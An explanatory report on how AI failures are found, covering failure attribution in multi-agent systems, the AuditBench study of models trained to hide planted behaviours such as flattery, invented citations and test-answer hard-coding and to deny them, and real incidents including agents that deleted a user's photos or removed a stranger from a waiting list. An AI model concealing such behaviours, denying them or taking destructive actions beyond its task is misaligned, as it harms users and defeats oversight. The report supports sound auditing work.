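A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Tools that read activations grew out of explanation methods for image classifiers, and an early test of those methods was discouraging. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the images. They tested whether an explanation could reveal this to her.

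The researchers trained classifiers to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They tested heat maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction, scores for concepts chosen by a person, and lists of influential training images. When the researchers knew which cue to look for, the heat maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes, but neither reliably revealed the blur. The heat maps also highlighted tags in models that didn't rely on them.

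They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who weren't warned about misleading cues gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with one, which is more doubtful but not a rejection. Among those who were warned, only people with concept scores rejected the model, with a median of 2.

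Newer tools remove one obstacle, because the investigator no longer has to name the suspect in advance. Sparse autoencoders break activations into features with short labels, such as "AI regulation". Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The natural language autoencoder, the tool in the macro case, consists of two models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure as:

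**variance explained = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)**

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well and still contain false details, and the tools often produced phrases that were not in the text. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and confirm them by other means.

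That approach helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian example, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found such data. A user could have reported the Russian reply but could not have found the cause.

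The activation tool's contribution is less clear. Karvonen and colleagues, including three of the tool's builders, found that a language model could guess the causes of this fault and three others in the same paper from descriptions of the behaviour alone. The developer still needed the training data to confirm the guess.

### Finding the faulty step in a multi-agent system

A multi-agent system divides a task among several AI agents, which pass work to one another. When the result is wrong, someone has to identify which agent made the mistake and at which step, a process called failure attribution.

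Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at one multinational organisation before building XAGEN, a diagnostic tool. One practitioner complained that agents keep going after something has clearly gone wrong. XAGEN turns the raw log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, and a language model scores each task's output against its goal. Users can add comments, change an agent's instructions and run the workflow again. Eight people tried it on two tasks, rated it above raw logs combined with a commercial dashboard, and liked the flowchart most. But people can like an explanation that does not help them, and the experiment didn't measure whether participants found more faults or found them faster.

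Other researchers have measured how accurately failures are diagnosed, mostly by AI models. Who&When is a collection of failed multi-agent runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), its creators reported that automated methods identified the right step in 25.5% of cases in one part of the collection and 8.8% in the other. By August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported 55.2% on the algorithm-generated cases and 29.3% on the hand-crafted ones. Its method identified the right agent more often, in 71.2% and 63.8% of cases respectively. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was also better at identifying the agent than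 the step.

Part of the difficulty is that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with their inputs, settings and tool logs, then varied how much of this information an AI diagnostician could see.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
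| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Full log and reruns | 67% | 33% |

The diagnostician also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full log fell to 59% for agents and 26% for steps. This is good evidence that more access helps, though the access is to inputs and settings, not activations. Whoever runs the system, sometimes the deployer, can log inputs and settings.

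The labels are uncertain. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and the agent assigned to check it lets it through, they blame the checker. When their experts first judged the step independently, they agreed only moderately well (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoided labels by testing whether a diagnosis could be used to repair the run. They restored a simulated retailer's back office to its state just before the chosen step, substituted one new action and let the same agent continue five times. To account for luck, they also ran five continuations with the original action.

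**causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action**

Grok 4.7 had the highest repair score of 13 models tested on 62 failures, at 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model could repair.

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor had to approve or replace it without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but was the weakest supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower at preventing failures than at repairing them on the same runs. A doctor signing a note, like the supervisor, has to decide without knowing whether anything is wrong, while a developer investigating a complaint already knows that something went wrong.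 Skill at diagnosing known failures may therefore be a poor guide to skill at preventing them.

### AuditBench

Failure attribution starts from a known failure, but developers also have to look for problems that nobody has reported, in models that may not reveal them when asked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well auditors can do this, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter the user in nearly every reply. Others show the behaviour only in certain settings, for instance by inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

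The researchers planted each behaviour by training models on either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess to the behaviour, using either examples of suitable denials alone or a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours and four combinations of training produced 56 models.

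The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and set that model's background instructions, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it listed ten guesses. A run succeeded if another model judged any guess correct. Each of the 13 settings had 896 runs, 16 per target model.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
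|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
| Dictating the first words of a reply, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, operated by the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from a standard set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work from outside the model. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text without the usual chat format. A model trained to conceal something as an assistant may reveal it when continuing a document. In the automated versions, a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results to the investigator.

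Five tools read or altered the model's activations, and their effect depended on how the model was trained. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and examples of denials, made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and denials, and lowered success by nearly four percentage points on models trained with KTO. Text completion also depended on training, succeeding in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, probably because completing documents resembles how those models learned the behaviour. On the hardest models, trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best represents a future model with a real hidden fault, so the 58.0% figure is not a forecast for audits in general.

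Activation tools did find some things that chat missed. Certain models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards regulation. The investigator did not know the topic in advance, the same situation in which Adebayo and colleagues' participants failed. However, two of the automated outside tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

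### From evidence to a correct guess

Some tools produced useful evidence that did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The investigator often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it had to operate text completion itself, it never did. When it could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in people, most of whom never clicked on the sources beside an answer. Automation helped in AuditBench because a second model tried many prompts for the investigator.

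A tool can also mislead the investigator. Investigators that read the results of the standard test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these investigators used those questions to pursue ideas from the results, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. With these results, the investigator identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Adjusting activations towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have.

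Recognising a clue is easier than working out what it means. One planted behaviour was to write code that hard-coded the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming competitions, a strong hint for anyone who already knows what the behaviour is. The investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

To judge a tool, a developer needs to know how often someone who doesn't know the answer will find the telling feature. A demonstration in which an expert points it out shows only that the evidence is there. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a real audit team might have to investigate as many as nine wrong leads along with the right one, without knowing which was right.

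### Whether deeper access finds more

Some evidence suggests that deeper access improves detection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a 2025 contest in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it queries did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test with an AI auditor that had no access to the training data. With the paper's new tool, the auditor found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the tool, it succeeded in under 3%, even when it had other tools for reading activations.

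Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model to make it describe its own learned behaviour. On AuditBench, an investigator with this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool they compared. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small. Training the adapter also requires models with known planted behaviours, roughly 600 in this case. When attached to a model that exploits flaws in its grading, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 related behaviours but never the objective behind them.

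Goyal and colleagues varied three audit resources: access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the network doing the audit. More queries and a larger network helped more than access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but access was decisive in catching a developer that reported a false response to a query. In detecting lies by four language models, the main gain came from reading the hidden layer nearest the output. Reading more layers didn't always help with new kinds of lies. A regulator negotiating with a company could therefore sometimes accept more queries instead of deeper access, depending on what the regulator wants to find.

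Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI model a transcript from CHIVE and asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders had all helped in tests with planted behaviours, but none of them improved the model's predictions here. Planting a behaviour tends to leave something out of place in the activations, such as a topic that the prompt never mentioned, whereas a natural failure often comes from something in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

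That experiment covers only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain, and developers can test those by changing the prompt. Activation tools would be most valuable where that check isn't possible, for example in finding out whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

Planted behaviours can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting often damages a model's other abilities. Across 19 models with planted behaviours, one common activation tool was better at recovering the behaviour when the model had stayed closer to the original. The planting may also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, which were not used for the main results, and only 7 showed their intended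 behaviour reliably enough to pass.

AuditBench's figure for ordinary chat does not estimate what users would notice either. The investigator knew there was something to find, had no other work to do and could guess ten times. Users have a task to finish and usually no reason to suspect the system. But they may know things that no audit of the model can reveal. If the speech recogniser garbles "penicillin", the drafting model never receives the word, so a tool that reads that model's activations cannot detect the error, but the patient could spot it by reading the note.

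## Which failures each audience can see

Who can see a failure depends mainly on whether one output reveals it, whether the reader knows the right answer, whether finding it requires comparing people or points in time, how rare it is, and whether anything conceals it. A patient can spot a penicillin allergy missing from an AI scribe's note by reading that one note, because she remembers her own allergies. But finding out whether the scribe drops allergies more often for patients with a strong accent requires comparing thousands of notes, more than any patient or doctor sees.

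### What it takes to see a failure

Anyone who reads English can tell that something is wrong when an English answer switches to Thai, but plausible errors are harder to catch. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases, and in 152 of them nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In one, the consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm recognised them as false after publication. In another, the coding agent of Lovable, a service that builds apps from written instructions, wrote an access check backwards, so it let in the people it should have blocked. Customers who couldn't read code had little chance of seeing the error. More than 170 apps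 went live with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

Agents can also fail without the people affected seeing what happened. One user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a computer, to tidy a desktop, and couldn't see what it was removing until about 15 years of family photographs were gone. Another agent took a stranger off a waiting list while exploring a booking system. The stranger could see that their place was gone but not that an AI agent was responsible, and many affected people are probably in the same position. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often such failures happen.

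Some failures look harmless one at a time. When ChatGPT began to mention goblins, users could notice them, but only OpenAI, its developer, could find out where they clustered. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a safety researcher at the company who had seen a few asked colleagues to count them. Use of the word had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. When users and staff noticed still more goblins in GPT-5.4, the company searched its traffic and found them concentrated among people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, which works out at nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The cause was a training reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures.

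The table gives a rough judgment of what each audience can see if it looks.

| Failure | End user | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled output, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Yes: one look is enough | Yes, if users pass it on or staff read samples | Yes: an automated check can find it, once someone writes one |
| Error about something the reader knows, such as "continue" for a drug the doctor has stopped | Usually: can compare the output with memory | Sometimes: staff who know the case can check it | Rarely: has no independent record of the truth |
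| Plausible error about something the reader doesn't know, such as an invented reference | Rarely: has no reason to look it up | Sometimes: can check samples against sources | Sometimes: can automate checks of public facts, but not private ones |
| Omission, such as a missing allergy | Rarely: nothing on the page points to the gap | Sometimes: can compare a sample of notes with recordings | Sometimes: can do the same for many notes, if it holds the recordings |
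| Decline in quality over time | Sometimes: heavy users notice, but can't rule out bad luck | Often, if it keeps logs and learns the outcomes | Often, if its tests resemble real use |
| Different error rates for two groups | No: sees too few cases | Only if it is large and records who belongs to which group | Sometimes: has enough cases, but may lack group labels and verified errors |
| Failure in one answer in 100,000 | Hardly ever, and then it looks like a fluke | Rarely: has too few uses | Sometimes: can search everyone's logs, but ordinary tests are too small |
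| Concealed behaviour, such as a hidden objective | No: the output looks normal | Rarely: sees outputs and perhaps logs | Sometimes: can question the model in unusual ways and inspect its activations |

End users are best at catching errors about facts outside the system, such as a patient's history or a customer's intentions. Developers are best at catching failures that show up across many outputs or inside the model, although even a prepared investigator with the best outside tool in AuditBench missed four in ten planted behaviours. A deployer's chance of catching failures depends heavily on its size and records.

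### Error rates of 4% and 2%

Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 4% of notes for one group of patients and 2% for another. To detect the difference, an investigator must check a certain number of notes, n, from each group:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups do not differ. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between p₁ and p₂. With rates of 0.04 and 0.02, the formula gives about 1,140 notes per group. The investigator would then expect roughly 46 errors for one group and 23 for the other.

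A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, half from each group, would need 114 working days to collect that many notes, and would have to check each one against what the patient said. If only one patient in ten belongs to the group with more errors, the doctor would need about 8,000 consultations, or 400 working days. A patient who finds an error in her own note learns almost nothing about the disparity, because she could easily have found one even if the scribe were equally accurate for both groups.

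Complaints are a poor substitute for checked notes. If the error rates in two groups are 4% and 2%, and doctors notice a fifth of the errors in each, they see rates of 0.8% and 0.4%, and detecting the difference takes about 5,850 notes per group. If they also report only 0.5% of what they notice, as in the invented example used earlier, it takes about 1.2 million per group. Doctors may also be better at noticing errors for some patients than for others. If they catch 20% of errors in the group with the higher rate and 40% in the group with the lower rate, both groups will produce the same number of complaints per note, and the complaints will not show the disparity.

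A developer with millions of notes has enough cases, but it also needs to know each patient's group, which it may not have recorded or may not be free to use. It also needs someone to verify the errors. A company can manage to check 2,280 notes by hand, but the number grows quickly as failures become rarer. For failure rates of 0.4% and 0.2%, it is about 11,700 notes per group.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

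Users have nevertheless exposed biases that developers' tests did not find. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) defines its title term as the ways people detect, examine and make sense of harmful system behaviour during ordinary use. The researchers collected 15 cases from news and social media and studied four in depth.

In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a wide screenshot of himself and a Black colleague. Twitter automatically cropped large images for previews, and the preview showed only the user, who was white. He swapped the two sides of the image and got the same result. Other users then posted long images with Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the cause, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

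The Twitter users who tested the cropping tool on celebrity photographs were doing by hand what a developer does in a controlled rerun. They could do this because every user could use the tool and see its output immediately. Twitter had said it tested the tool for bias before using it. A few photographs aren't enough to calculate an error rate, but they gave others a reason to measure one, and researchers later did so for both race and gender.

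Someone had complained about the same algorithm in January 2019, when it cropped two women's heads out of a picture but kept two men's. Few people joined in, and nothing changed. Shen and colleagues suggest that attention to racial justice in 2020 may explain part of the difference, but they leave the question open.

The other two cases in the closer study involved ratings. On Booking.com, hotel guests who chose the lowest option for everything found that the site turned their scores into 2.5 out of 10. Each guest knew what score they had meant to give, so one output was enough to reveal the problem. On Yelp, a review site, business owners suspected that the company hid favourable reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. Proving this would have required comparing firms that refused with firms that paid. Owners whose reviews stayed up had little reason to post about it. The Yelp complaint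 led to nearly 700 lawsuits and wide publicity, but nobody proved the bias. The Booking.com bias was real and attracted little notice, though the company eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

Developers may miss such problems because they don't share their users' backgrounds or don't foresee how people will use a product. Shen and colleagues cite a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. After release, the team learned from users that the system labelled mosques and synagogues "churches", an error that a worshipper at either could have recognised from a single caption.

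The 15 cases started from well-known examples, so they show that users can find such failures but not how often they do. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied how users divide the work of auditing. They collected 17,984 tweets about four systems, labelled 1,800 by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The systems were Twitter's cropping tool; ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed people the often offensive labels a computer gave their photographs; Portrait AI, an app that often redrew people of other races as white; and Apple Card, a credit card that gave some husbands far higher limits than their wives. One man's limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score.

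Li and colleagues found five kinds of tweet: those that proposed a cause, offered evidence for or against one, passed the news on, placed it in a wider context, or mainly expressed outrage. Passing the news on and expressing outrage appeared especially important for getting a response. At least three of the four cases led to some change, but all four had attracted a lot of attention on one platform, so we can't tell from the study what happens to a failure that only a handful of people see. Attention also doesn't add evidence. A married couple who compare their credit limits have two cases, which can raise a suspicion, but establishing a pattern takes more cases, not thousands of retweets of the same two.

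Tools that help users test AI systems may lead more people to look for failures. *WeAudit* (2025) describes one that lets users test image generators and report what they find to practitioners. Four months after trying it, 15 of the 17 people who answered a follow-up survey said it had changed their awareness of how AI could cause harm, and about half of the respondents had since looked for problems in systems they used. Those who answered were probably the most interested, so other users might not respond as well.

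People can report only what strikes them as wrong. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that user audits mainly find harms that people experience as unpleasant, and can miss harms that develop through a person's interactions with a personalised system. Flattery is an example, since many people enjoy it. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much only after a public episode in April 2025. Users of a personalised system also can't easily compare experiences, because each of them gets different answers.

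### Failures that draw no reaction

Most failures in chatbot conversations seem to pass without comment. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It marked 62,557 as failures of some kind. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these and gave one in 12%. The remaining 9% were mixed.

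These figures measure whether users reacted to a failure, which can differ from whether they noticed it. A user who sees a bad answer may just close the window, and abrupt departures were the most common pattern among the failures. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share without a sign fell to 50%. The high overall failure rate also suggests that the standard for failure was strict. Two AI models agreed on 94% of the labels, but users might not have agreed with them.

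Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the users' prompts to four newer models. Failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. This is weak evidence about today's users, because no user read the new answers, so none could have objected to them. A stronger result is that visible failures were most closely associated with software development, where an error often stops the program from running and many users are experts.

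Developers can also look for indirect signs of failure. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to review millions of conversations and record where a user's mood gets worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to break the company's published rules for model behaviour. In some of them, the reviewing models flagged problems that no human user seemed able to perceive. Developers can therefore use signs of irritation to find failures that users never report, but not failures that leave users content.

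### Rare failures and tests before release

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000. In June 2025, ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day, according to a paper that Potts and Sudhof cite. At that volume, the same failure would occur about 26,000 times a day, but someone who sent 20 messages a day would see it about once in 14 years and would have good reason to treat it as a fluke.

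Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a specific unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, so they could extrapolate to many more. Their forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But a developer has to choose which behaviour to forecast, and users often complain about behaviours nobody thought to test.

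Developers can also build tests from real use. In the method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), they take past conversations, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next reply and check the results. This covers ordinary situations that test writers might not think of, and it gives a predicted failure rate that developers can compare with the real one after release. Agents are the hardest to test this way because a faithful rerun may require restoring files, accounts or websites to an earlier state. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such direct measurement still has limited resolution for very rare behaviour.

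### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

Two accounts by Anthropic allow a rough check of the table of failure types. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains the faults and why they took so long to find.

On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers made the problem far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. After one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so one person could get a run of poor answers while a colleague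 using the same model noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

On 25 August, a faulty setting on other servers began to give high probabilities to words and characters that should almost never appear. Some users got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, or obvious mistakes in code.

The remaining fault, which began at about the same time, was in the step that chooses the next token. Claude calculates a probability for each candidate and picks from the most likely ones. A shortcut for finding them sometimes returned the wrong candidates and dropped the best. Engineers had worked around a related symptom in December 2024, and the workaround unintentionally hid this deeper bug. They removed the workaround on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could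 work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not sent as feedback, so a feedback report was useful both as a warning and as an example engineers could open. But users reported different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect these reports with recent server changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change.

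Anthropic stopped the stray characters on 2 September, after eight days. It began to fix the routing on 4 September, 30 days after that error started. It reversed the token-selection change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users on 9 September for "detailed community reports" that helped to identify and isolate the bugs.

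Some deployers had almost no chance of seeing the routing error. On Google's cloud service, it affected fewer than one Sonnet 4 request in 250,000, so a company that bought Claude there could have checked thousands of answers without finding a case. The company's users might have read about the problem online and blamed it for an unrelated bad answer.

In *Anthropic full postmortem* (Kellogg, 2025), a user welcomed the postmortem's detail but felt that it was the minimum level of transparency and that customers deserved more. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, including some that would run continuously on the systems its customers use.

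### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code again complained of a decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect the service through which other companies use Claude.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It wanted to shorten delays that could make the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much less waiting. A message in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. Anthropic knew about the change from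 the start, but it learned from users how much they minded.

The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude normally keeps a record of its earlier reasoning so that it can see why it made each edit. To save costs, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program also cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less memory of its reasons, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also used up people's usage allowances faster than expected.

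Human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of tests had all missed the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. It later gave two of its models the faulty code to review, with the other code they needed for context, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

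On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, in most cases, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

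Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The company says it was able to identify and fix the faults because people used the feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

One customer came close to the monitoring that a large deployer can do. According to LeadDev, an AMD executive named Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading files before acting to editing them straight away. She could show a decline across thousands of sessions, which she could not have done from a single bad afternoon, but only Anthropic could connect it to particular product changes.

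Many users were angry about how long Anthropic had taken to agree with them that Claude Code had declined. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), customers describe feeling "gaslit", and some say they cancelled their subscriptions. Nolan reports that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later that it had made some changes for their benefit. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but was unhappy that it took a month. Anthropic replied that it had documented the causes in full and shipped the fixes.

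Some customers also suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it does not deliberately degrade its models. The suspicion had some basis, since the company had reduced the default effort, though it said it did so mainly to cut delays. Users noticed the symptoms well before Anthropic confirmed them, but they couldn't tell from the symptoms that there were three causes.

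| Fault | What a user could see | Days until Anthropic began to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | Runs of weaker answers | 30 |
| Stray characters, 2025 | An obvious error in one answer | 8 |
| Wrong token choice, 2025 | Occasional odd or weaker answers | About 10, or 18 for one model |
| Lower reasoning effort, 2026 | Less capable work than before | 34 |
| Lost reasoning, 2026 | Forgetfulness within a session | 15 |
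| Limit on length, 2026 | Slightly worse code | 4 |

The pattern partly fits the table of failure types. The two faults that lasted longest showed up mainly as a decline in quality, which can only be established by comparing answers over time. The stray characters were obvious in a single answer and lasted eight days. The length limit doesn't fit, because its effect was subtle but Anthropic removed it fastest, though by then the company was already investigating and knew where to look. Six faults at one company are too few to separate the effect of visibility from other influences on repair time.

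The two episodes show that a developer can have the code, the logs and the history of every change and still miss a decline that its customers are describing. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised better evaluations of its production systems. The 2026 faults were in the product built on top of those systems, which may be why the new evaluations didn't reveal them sooner. This time Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public.

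Use by staff has worked better elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests before letting staff use the model again.

### Failures that leave no account

Anthropic wrote both accounts because many people had complained in public. Companies have less reason to publish a postmortem about a fault their own tests caught before release, so these cases can't show what share of failures users find first. Anthropic also chose what to include. Outsiders can compare the dates in the accounts with public complaints, but they can't check the internal tests or the search for causes.

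Claude Code's customers are also unusual because most are programmers, who can see whether code runs, often use the tool for hours a day, and know how to write a reproducible bug report. If an AI medical scribe became slightly worse at recording allergies, its users would be watching less closely, and few could supply a reproducible example.

Anthropic's accounts, the 695 incidents and the 15 everyday audits all leave out failures that nobody noticed. The routing error suggests how a failure could go unnoticed. For its first 24 days, it affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests, and complaints jumped only when the traffic change made it much more common. Without that change, Anthropic might have taken far longer to find the error, or might have replaced the servers for other reasons and never known about it.

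## Why people report failures, stay silent or conceal them

A doctor who notices that an AI scribe has left out a penicillin allergy can type it back in and go on to the next patient. Telling the scribe's developer takes extra time, and most of the benefit goes to other doctors and their patients. A user who considers only their own interests will report the failure if:

**chance that the report changes something × benefit to the user > cost of reporting**

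A report adds nothing to the chance of a fix if the developer would have fixed the fault anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting a fault in an AI scribe costs a doctor $4 of working time, a fix would save the doctor $200 of checking, and the report raises the chance of a fix by one percentage point. The doctor's expected gain is $2, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the doctor stays silent. But if 10,000 doctors use the scribe and each would save $200, the report is worth $20,000 to them as a group.

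Unlike most users, some clinics, AI companies and their employees have a reason to hide an AI failure, because disclosing it could lead to a lawsuit, bad press or a lost job.

### Leaving instead of complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers respond when a product gets worse. They can stop buying it (exit), or complain to the company, to a higher authority or in public (voice). A company that loses customers can tell that something is wrong, but not what. Someone who can switch to another chatbot in a minute has little reason to write a complaint first.

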